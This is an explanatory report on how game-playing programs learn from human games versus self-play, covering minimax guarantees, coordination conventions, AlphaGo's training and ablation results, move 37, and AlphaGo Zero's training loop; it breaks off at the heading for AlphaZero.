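# Human-data imitation versus self-play in superhuman game agents

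## Learning from human games and learning by self-play

A program can learn to play chess, Go or another strategy game from the moves people chose in thousands or millions of past games. It can also learn through self-play, repeatedly playing copies of itself while training reinforces winning play. Several well-known systems have used both methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves, used no human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo.

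Game-playing programs came to rely on learning, whether from human games or self-play, rather late. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on such programs, describes the earlier design, in which one function looks ahead through possible moves and another scores each resulting position. Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs relied heavily on chess knowledge that people had put in by hand. Backgammon was an early exception. By 1995, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network trained by self-play, had reached master level. For other games, most researchers still considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. About two years later, AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with look-ahead.

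### Policies, values and ratings

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible move in a position. The probability of move $a$ in position $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In current programs, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. A *value function* estimates the expected result of the game from a given position. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.2 means that the player to move should win about 60% of the time, ignoring draws.

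*Imitation learning* fits a policy to recorded human moves. Researchers also call it behavioural cloning, or supervised learning from human data. Take a collection $D$ of pairs, each consisting of a position and the move that a person played there. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded moves as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

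*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) treats this as ordinary classification, with the position as the input and the human move as the correct label. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative of the same sum, apart from averaging.

Suppose 100 people reached the same position, and 70 played move A while 30 played move B. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to A, the objective for this position is $70 \log p + 30 \log(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.7$. The best possible imitator therefore plays A 70% of the time and B 30%. This holds even if B wins the game and A loses it, because no term in the objective depends on who won.

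In *self-play*, a program trains on games against current or earlier copies of itself. Typically, it plays a batch of games, adjusts its policy towards the choices that turned out well and its value function towards the actual results, and then uses the updated version to play the next batch. The program learns from the results of the games, so nobody has to supply examples of good moves.

*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before moving. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying them all. Each simulated line follows moves that have a high probability under the policy or that have done well in earlier simulations. When the line reaches a new position, the value function scores it, and the program averages that score into its estimate for every move along the way. After the simulations, the program favours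 the moves it has tried most often. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the search probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network does alone. So search can strengthen a policy from any source, including human games.

Most comparisons of playing strength use the *Elo rating*. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Ratings come from results against a particular pool of opponents, and they reduce each player's strength to a single number, which can't represent cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If three players who always show rock, paper and scissors respectively played a round robin, they would end with equal ratings, although each always loses to one of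 the others.

### What self-play guarantees against an opponent

In the game of matching pennies two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. Even wins a point from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a point from Even if they differ. This makes it a *two-player zero-sum game*, one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Say Even shows heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$. Multiplying out the four cases gives Even an average gain per round of

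$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

At $p = 1/2$ the first factor is zero, so the average is zero for every $q$, and Odd cannot profit even from knowing Even's full policy. Odd can exploit any other $p$. If Even shows heads 60% of the time, for example, Odd can show tails every time and gain 0.2 points a round on average. A program that learned by imitating players with this habit would copy the same weakness.

In matching pennies, the *equilibrium* is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition as $V_i(\pi) \geq V_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})$ for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi'_i$, where $V_i$ is the average result for player $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies.

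With two players and a zero sum, that condition has a consequence which it lacks elsewhere. Let the equilibrium give player 1 an average result of $v$. By definition player 2 cannot gain by switching to something else. But whatever player 2 fails to gain, player 1 fails to lose, so no switch by player 2 can push player 1 below $v$. Player 1 can fix the equilibrium policy in advance and count on at least $v$, on average, against anybody. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that finite games of this kind always have such a value:

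$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

This is the minimax guarantee. If neither side starts with an advantage, $v$ is an even result, so a player who follows the equilibrium policy does not lose on average.

In theory, self-play can do without human examples in games like chess and Go because, if it converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and in two-player zero-sum games every equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, conclude that nobody, including a human champion, can exploit a fully converged policy. A program with such a policy doesn't need a model of how people play and may never have faced a human opponent.

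This has two limits. First, self-play has to converge, and a naive version may not. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays the best response to its own latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Bakhtin and colleagues proved in 2021 that an exact, table-based form of their algorithm reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the version they could run in practice replaces the table with neural networks and the exact calculation with samples. For large games, the theorem describes only the ideal case, and only matches can show how close a program has come to it. Second, the policy protects against losses but doesn't exploit an opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, against an Odd who shows heads 90% of the time, playing half and half still earns nothing on average, while always showing heads would earn 0.8 points a round.

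### Where the guarantee lapses

When both players share one score, the equilibrium condition means that a partner cannot raise the score by switching strategies, but it does not guarantee a minimum score if the partner does switch.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the program picks the branch where the opponent's best reply would leave it with 3 points. The human opponent replies badly, so the program gets 7. In the cooperative tree, where the players share a score, the program picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays correctly. The human partner makes a mistake, and they get 1, the worst possible result. Assuming that the other player will play well is safe against an opponent but can lead to poor results with a partner.

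A program trained by self-play can do badly with people even if it has made no mistake. In a game where two players each choose North or South without talking, and score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, everyone choosing North is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing South. Each is a *convention*, one of several possible ways to coordinate, and works only if the others follow it too. A program that practises with its own copy will most likely settle on one of them, and which one depends on chance events early in training. If it settles on South and then plays with people who choose North 90% of the time, it will score only 0.1 on average.

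| Policy | Average score with its own copy | Average score among these people |
|---|---|---|
| Always South (one outcome of self-play) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Always North (the other outcome of self-play) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| North 90% of the time (imitation) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| North half of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program that learned South succeeds every time in training but fails nine times in ten with people. More self-play would not help, because its self-play score is already perfect. A program that imitates people does far better with them, succeeding with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, though it also copies their habit of choosing South one time in ten. A program does best if it learns from the human record that people mostly go North, and then always goes North itself.

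That last policy uses human data only to identify which convention is in force, and learns the rest by optimisation. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this combination in simulated traffic, where agents from separate self-play runs ended up driving on different sides of the road. They added an imitation term, the same sum of log-probabilities as above, to the self-play objective and computed it on a small sample of the existing group's behaviour. The resulting agents learned the group's convention far more often than agents trained by self-play alone, even when the sample was too small for imitation alone to yield a good policy. The groups in these experiments were other trained agents, though, which keep to their conventions more reliably than people do.

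A program can sometimes learn to coordinate with strangers without any human data. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider a game with ten levers, nine worth 1.0 and one worth 0.9, in which two players score only if they pull the same lever. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1.0 levers, so they score 1.0 with themselves but fail with partners from a separate training run. Hu and colleagues instead trained each agent with a partner whose view of the levers was randomly relabelled. This prevents the agents from agreeing on a particular 1.0 lever, so both learn to pull the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 with a stranger. The method depends on the game having an option that differs from the rest. North and South are interchangeable under the rules, so a program needs human data to learn that people prefer North.

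Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however much computing power it had.

The guarantee can also fail with more than two players, even if the scores still add up to a constant, because some players can gain together at another's expense. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, self-play from scratch produced an agent that did badly among human-like players. But similar methods have worked well in six-player poker, where cooperation matters much less.

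### Does a program have to compete?

Silver and colleagues opened their AlphaGo Zero paper by remarking that human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn to replicate expert decisions. The concern is understandable, because a program best meets the imitation objective by reproducing the human mixture of moves, errors included. But a program can also play its most probable move instead of sampling from that mixture, add search, or train further on results, and each of these can make its play differ from that of the people it learned from. It remains disputed whether a program must compete in order to exceed human strategic and social competence, or whether imitation, search or feedback from outcomes can be enough.

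*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes the broadest case for interaction. It describes a hypothetical solitary game on a Go board in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The paper argues that each learner's progress changes the problem the others face, so old solutions stop working and everyone has to find new ones. It calls the resulting sequence of self-generated challenges an *autocurriculum*. Self-play is an example, with an opponent who is always about as good as the learner. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues,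 2024), which Leibo also co-wrote, adds that a beginner who trained directly against a grandmaster would never win and so would get no signal to learn from. It also argues that a fixed record limits a learner to what the record contains, so imitation alone cannot produce a continuing series of innovations, whereas interacting agents keep producing the new data that new competence requires.

Leibo and colleagues count cooperation as well as competition as a source of challenges. A group that shares a fishery, for example, needs rules to prevent overfishing, and then someone has to enforce them, which is a new problem of the same type. Competition may also stop producing anything new. Contests can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a self-play program that forgets how to beat its older versions can start losing to them again, which is why successful programs often keep a varied pool of past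 opponents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues go further and argue that in two-player zero-sum games the variety of worthwhile strategies shrinks as skill rises, so the learner's experience becomes repetitive. Both works are perspective pieces that argue from biology and from other people's experiments. They make it plausible that a learner needs a changing source of problems, but whether that source has to be a rival is a separate question that needs evidence from particular systems.

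"Exceeding humans" can also mean several things. A program may outplay the people in its training data, which is a modest feat if they were beginners. It may beat the best people alive. Or it may take one person's place in a group and do better there than people do. The last two are nearly the same in a two-player contest like Go, where doing well among people just means beating them. They differ in the North and South game, which has no opponent to beat. A person drawn from that population averages 0.82 with another, while a program that always goes North averages 0.9, entirely by matching the choice most people make.

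Competition is also distinct from outcome feedback and search, which tend to accompany it. *Outcome feedback* is any training signal that depends on the result, with or without another party. The solitary player on the Go board has it, and so do the lever-pulling agents, which learned by self-play without competing because both sides received the same score. Deep Blue used search, looking ahead on a vast scale, but did not learn by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero combined competition, outcome feedback and search, so its strength does not reveal which of them it needed. Finding out requires comparisons that change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

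Imitation also benefits indirectly from competition, because the recorded moves come from people who had spent years trying to beat one another. A program that copies those moves picks up some of what the players learned.

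## How AlphaGo combined human games with self-play

Go is too large to search exhaustively. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That gives roughly $10^{360}$ lines of play in Go and $10^{123}$ in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reduces the search with a policy, which narrows it to the more probable moves, and a value function, which evaluates positions without playing each line out to the end. The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo already used Monte Carlo tree search with policies that predicted expert moves, and they played at the level of strong amateurs. They lacked a good value function, which many researchers thought was infeasible for Go.

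DeepMind trained a policy on human games, improved a copy of it by self-play, and then used the improved copy to generate games for a value network. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes these steps as fairly standard. Their order matters more for this report, because human games enter at nearly every stage.

### Copying strong amateurs

DeepMind trained the imitating policy on games from KGS, an online Go server, played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the server's amateur scale. The 160,000 games contained 29.4 million positions. DeepMind kept a million for testing and trained a 13-layer network on the rest, which took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The network correctly predicted the human player's move in 57.0% of the test positions, while the best result from any other group was 44.4%. Its input included some hand-coded Go knowledge, such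 as the number of empty points next to each group of stones and whether a "ladder" (a long, forced chase) would end in a capture. With only the board and the recent moves as input, accuracy fell slightly, to 55.7%.

The version that scored 57.0% was not the one DeepMind used in matches. It averaged the network's predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match network scored 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. When each network simply played its own moves, the slower one won 69% of the games between them. When each was used inside AlphaGo's search, the slower one won 5%, because the faster network let the program examine many more positions in the same time.

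DeepMind also trained a much cruder imitator, the *rollout policy*, on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It uses only small local patterns and matches 24.2% of human moves, but it chooses a move in two microseconds. The search uses it for *rollouts*, where it plays both sides from a given position to the end of the game just to see who wins.

### Playing against earlier versions

For the self-play stage, DeepMind copied the imitating network and let the copy play 10,000 batches of 128 games. Its opponent in each batch was an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool that gained a new member every 500 batches. The pool kept the policy from adapting too closely to its own latest version. After each game, the program adjusted its parameters $\theta$ for every move $a_t$ played in a position $s_t$:

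$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; z_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Without $z_t$, the formula would be the update for imitation learning, with the program's own moves in place of human ones. Multiplying by $z_t$ makes the policy more likely to repeat its moves from games it won and less likely to repeat those from games it lost. This method is called *policy gradient*. Every move in a won game gets the same credit, even a blunder, so it takes many games for the training to favor good moves over bad ones. Training on the 1.28 million games took one day.

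The resulting policy, playing without search, won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy it started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2 dan on KGS. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

Self-play accounts for only part of the rise from 11% to 85%, because AlphaGo's imitating policy was already much better than the earlier network. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues report in their supplementary results, it won 55% of its games against Pachi without search, with a 95% interval of 47% to 62%. On the Elo scale, an 11% win rate puts a player about 360 points below Pachi, while 55% puts it about 35 points above and 85% about 300 above. By this rough count, better imitation contributed about 400 points and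 self-play about 265. Self-play's share may be even smaller, because Pachi ran four times as many simulations per move against the imitating policy as against the self-play policy.

### Why the value network needed self-play games

DeepMind tried to train a value function by giving a network positions from human games on KGS, along with who won each game, but the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual result, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

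The human record contains too few results. Its 160,000 games supply about 184 positions each, but successive positions differ by a single stone, and all positions from the same game share one result. A network can therefore do well in training by matching each position to its game and outputting that game's winner. Taking just one position from each game would remove the repetition but leave only 160,000 examples.

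DeepMind avoided this shortage by generating more than 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The value network's error was then 0.226 in training and 0.234 on test positions, so it was memorising very little. The two test errors seem to come from different kinds of game, which makes the gap between training and test error a better guide to memorisation than the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234. The improvement did not depend on the games being superhuman or played by a program, so 30 million recorded human games might have worked as well, had they existed.

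DeepMind used both policies to generate each game. It picked a random point in the game, had the imitating policy play the moves before it, inserted one random legal move, and then had the self-play policy finish. The network learned from the position just after the random move. This gave it a wide variety of positions, with openings that resembled human ones.

The quality of play mattered to some extent. The team also derived a value function from the policy trained to imitate human moves, and it performed worse in AlphaGo than the one derived from the self-play policy. This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether improving through competition helps beyond providing a large number of game results. The paper does not report the size of the difference.

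The value network consistently evaluated positions from human expert games more accurately than averaged rollouts from the crude rollout policy did. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts from the full self-play policy while using 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search combines them

AlphaGo's search keeps three numbers for every move $a$ it might make in a position $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the probability from the imitating policy, $N(s,a)$ is how often the search has tried the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of those tries, between −1 and 1. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

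$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{T}}{1+N(s,a)}\,P(s,a)$$

until it reaches a position at the edge of the explored tree. Here $T$ is the number of tries so far for all the moves in the position together. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has so far neglected. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, so in the long run the average score decides. The constant $c$, which was 5 in the match against Fan Hui, sets how much the program explores.

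At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position $s_L$ in two ways and mixes the answers:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v(s_L) + \lambda\,z_L$$

Here $v(s_L)$ is the value network's estimate and $z_L$ is the result of one rollout. DeepMind got the best play with $\lambda = 0.5$, an equal mix of the two. When its time runs out, the program plays the most visited move.

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when $P$ came from the imitating policy than when it came from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy won more than 80% of games between the two. They suggest that this is because people choose among a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

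The selection rule shows why that could matter. Suppose neither policy ranks the best move first, but the imitating policy gives it a probability of 0.1 and the self-play policy gives it 0.001. After 100 simulations, if the move is still untried, its bonus is $5 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 5$ with the imitating policy and 0.05 with the self-play policy. Average scores cannot differ by more than 2, so the search will have tried the move long before then with the imitating policy, but may still not have tried it with the self-play policy. Spreading probability over several moves weakens a policy that plays alone, but is less of a problem when the policy only proposes moves for the search to check. This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a presumption and does not measure how diverse the two policies' proposals were or give a margin for the comparison.

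### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two. During the formal match AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

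The following March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, was a far stronger player than Fan Hui, but the program had also improved. In their later AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues say the Seoul version used "a similar approach" to the first, and they rate it at 3,739, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat Fan. The published tests of AlphaGo's components all concern the earlier version, so they don't explain the gain of roughly 600 points.

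### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, but it was farther from the edge of the board than usual. Dean recounts that almost all the commentators said no human would play it, and that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Lee lost the game and later called the program creative. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, apparently based on what the program had learned about human play.

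Move 37 has become a standard example of AI going beyond its human teachers. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, described it that way in a post for the match's tenth anniversary, which Kyunghyang Shinmun covered in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’* in March 2026. The newspaper adds that the move turned out to be decisive. The main developer of KataGo, a newer Go program that learned from self-play, disagrees in an online discussion, *what was so great about move 37*. He writes that modern programs' evaluations of the game change little around that point, and that these programs rate Lee's reply as sound and other moves about as highly.

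He also argues that deep calculation would not have found the move, because it starts no sharp tactics. Choosing it requires judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later. A recent KataGo network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any search. Self-play training can thus make a move look natural even if it looked almost impossible based on human games.

If the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul took its move probabilities from the imitating policy, as the first version did, it must have chosen move 37 for other reasons. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the constant from the Fan Hui match, the exploration bonus for the untried move is about 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million. The search would therefore have tried it only after many simulations of more conventional moves. The bonus would then have shrunk with each visit,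 so only good scores from the value network and the rollouts could have made it the most visited move. The value network is the more likely source of those scores because the move depends on long-range judgement, but Google published no scores for the position that would confirm this.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also weaker evidence of superhuman play than it sounds. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, and Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a human choosing that move. A policy trained on the games of thousands of players estimates what a typical one of them would do, and Lee was not typical. Move 37 does show that AlphaGo could choose a move to which the policy it had learned from people gave a low probability, but AlphaGo's strength has to be judged from its results.

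### How much came from each ingredient

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which they removed AlphaGo's components one or two at a time. They anchored the rating scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 and gave every program five seconds per move. The best earlier program, the commercial Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo | Uses the value network from self-play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
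| Imitating policy alone, no search | No | 1,517 |
| Search with imitating policy and rollouts | No | 2,416 |
| Search with imitating policy and value network | Yes | 2,177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, no policy network | Yes | 2,077 |
| Search with all three | Yes | 2,890 |

The version rated 2,416 used search with a policy and rollouts learned from human games, and nothing in it came from self-play. It won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, though it ran on eight GPUs and Crazy Stone used none. It also scored higher than the version that had the value network but no rollouts. Adding the value network raised its rating by 474 points, and the full program beat the version without it in 95% of their games. This gain was self-play's entire contribution to the finished AlphaGo in this test, because the self-play policy was not used in the search, only to generate games for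 training the value network.

These ratings also allow a rough comparison with the KGS players AlphaGo had copied, who ranked from 6 to 9 dan. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with about one amateur rank, and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on the server. By that measure, the imitating policy alone played at about 4 dan, clearly below those players. With search it played at about 8 dan, within their range, and only the version that also had the value network was clearly above it. The comparison is rough because the programs' KGS ranks were the highest they ever reached, sometimes with other versions of the software. But it suggests that imitation alone produced a weaker player than the people it copied, that search made up the difference, and that self-play helped the program surpass them.

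More search made AlphaGo much stronger without any further learning. With the same networks and two seconds per move, its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with forty. Spreading the work over many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, raised it to 3,140, above Fan Hui's rating. This distributed version played him.

The tournament cannot show whether AlphaGo needed the human games, because every version in it used them somewhere. Even the value network learned from games whose openings came from the policy trained to imitate humans, which was also the starting point for the self-play policy. The tournament also cannot separate the effect of competition from that of outcome feedback, since the value network benefited from both better opponents and millions of separate game results. To find out what self-play could do alone, DeepMind had to train AlphaGo Zero, which later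 beat the version that played in Seoul by 100 games to 0.

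## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero started with random network weights and the rules of Go, which its search used to list legal moves and score finished games. It could also use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. Its input was the stones in the current position and the previous seven positions, without AlphaGo's hand-coded features. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say it was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The 100–0 win seems to support this explanation, but AlphaGo Zero also differed from the program it beat in many ways besides its use of human games.

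### The training loop

AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that takes a position $s$ and produces both a probability $p_a$ for every move and a value $v$. Its search selects moves almost exactly as AlphaGo's did, but it has no rollouts, so it scores each new position a simulation reaches using only the network's value.

To generate training data, the program plays both sides of a game. In each position it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and counts how often the search visited each move. It then chooses move $a$ with probability

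$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits and $\tau$ is the temperature. For the first 30 moves the temperature is one, so a move with twice the visits is twice as likely. After that it is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of a quarter, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network would have ignored.

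When the game ends, the program stores every position together with the search probabilities $\pi$ and the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The network trains on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the network's predicted value matches the game's result, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the parameters small, which limits overfitting.

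Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the lines that begin with A turn out badly, and the search ends with 400 visits to A, 1,120 to B and 80 to C. At a temperature of one, the search probabilities are 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is about 1.09 and would fall to about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search probabilities, so training moves probability from A to B. If the network estimated the value at 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and training raises the estimate.

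After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, with both using search. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network and generates the next games. Its better probabilities and values make the search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from.

The second term of the loss is the one used for imitation learning, with the search in place of a human expert. AlphaGo Zero's policy therefore learns by imitation, but the search it imitates improves whenever the policy does. The game's result trains only the value, while the policy gets a separate target from the search for each position. AlphaGo's self-play stage would have rewarded a blunder in a won game, but in AlphaGo Zero the blunder does no harm if the search has identified it.

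The loop can start from random play because even random games have winners. A side that has captured many stones tends to win, so the value function can learn this early, and the search will then favour captures. This fits Silver and colleagues' description of the program's games after three hours of training, in which it greedily pursued captures, much like a human beginner.

### The 3-day and 40-day runs

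The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Its network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut connection around them that makes a very deep network easier to train. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the same conditions as the Seoul match, with two hours per player, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on the difference in strength, but that limit is high, because even a player with a lead of 600 Elo points has less than a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row.

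For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network to 40 blocks and trained it from scratch for 40 days, on 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament at five seconds per move, with opponents including AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 5,185 |
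| AlphaGo Master | As a starting point | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master is 327 points, which gives it an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-327/400}} \approx 0.87.$$

In a separate 100-game match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero won 89–11. Chance typically moves the score in such a match by three or four games, so the result fits the ratings well.

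Search accounts for 2,130 points of AlphaGo Zero's rating, but the network was still rated above Fan Hui's 2,908 when it simply played its most probable move without search. AlphaGo's policy network, trained to imitate human moves, was rated only 1,517 without search. The highest ratings in the table are harder to relate to human strength. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, but those few games are a weak basis for comparing the programs with people.

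### Which comparison isolates the human games?

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Lee does not isolate the effect of human training data, because AlphaGo Lee also had an older network, hand-coded inputs and rollouts. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design alone by training four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, these gains come close to the whole 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero. Adding them gives only a rough estimate, because the final program also had a larger network and all four designs learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already produced. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of the gap to the absence of human games.

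AlphaGo Master is a closer match to AlphaGo Zero, with the same network architecture, learning algorithm and type of search. But it began by learning from human games and kept the hand-coded features and rollouts, so any of these could have contributed to the 327-point difference. Master is more informative about the supposed ceiling on systems that learn from people, because self-play took it well past the best professionals even though it had started from human games.

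DeepMind also trained a version of the 20-block network on amateur games from KGS, which gives the cleanest comparison with self-play. The loss was the same, except that the human player's move replaced the search probabilities and the error in predicting the winner had only a hundredth of the weight. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training.

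Silver and colleagues also tested the networks on professional games that neither had trained on:

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Trained by self-play for 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting what professionals would play but much worse at beating other programs. Move-matching accuracy is therefore a poor guide to strength, at least between networks trained on different data. The human-trained network was also worse at predicting winners, according to the errors in the paper's table, given here, although the paper's text says it was better.

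This control rules out the architecture as the explanation for self-play's advantage, but several other differences remain. Self-play supplied 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as the KGS collection. For each position, it supplied the search's probabilities for all the moves, whereas the human records gave only the move played. Its games also improved as training went on. The experiment shows that self-play with search worked better as training than this collection of amateur games, but not whether the benefit came from competing, from having more results, or from copying a search instead of a person.

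The human games also turned out to be more useful than they had seemed in 2016, when DeepMind's value network memorised them. The apparent shortage of human data was partly a problem with the training method. When the team trained one network to predict both moves and winners, with a low weight on the winners, the error on unseen KGS games fell to 0.185, half the 0.37 the team lists for the earlier attempt.

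### What AlphaGo Zero found out about Go

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what Go players had worked out over centuries. After 19 hours of training, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. By 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once, and in one published game White won by half a point. Silver and colleagues tracked five *joseki*, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and all five appeared in its games.

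AlphaGo Zero learned in a different order from people. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This is probably because a person can follow a ladder's diagonal path by eye, while the program had to look many moves ahead or learn a relationship between stones on opposite sides of the board. AlphaGo avoided this problem because its programmers gave it information about ladders as an input.

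AlphaGo Zero learned some sequences that human professionals play, then moved away from them. After ten hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often included a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common in professional games. Later it preferred a variation that professionals had not known. Training only to match professional moves would not have led a program to drop the 3-3 invasion, because dropping it would have made its predictions less accurate.

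The program still chose the same move as professionals about half the time. Silver and colleagues suggest that its lower accuracy at predicting their moves may mean it had learned a qualitatively different way of playing. But its accuracy was only three to five percentage points below the human-trained network's, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the gap reflects a new strategy or many small choices between nearly equal moves.

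### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

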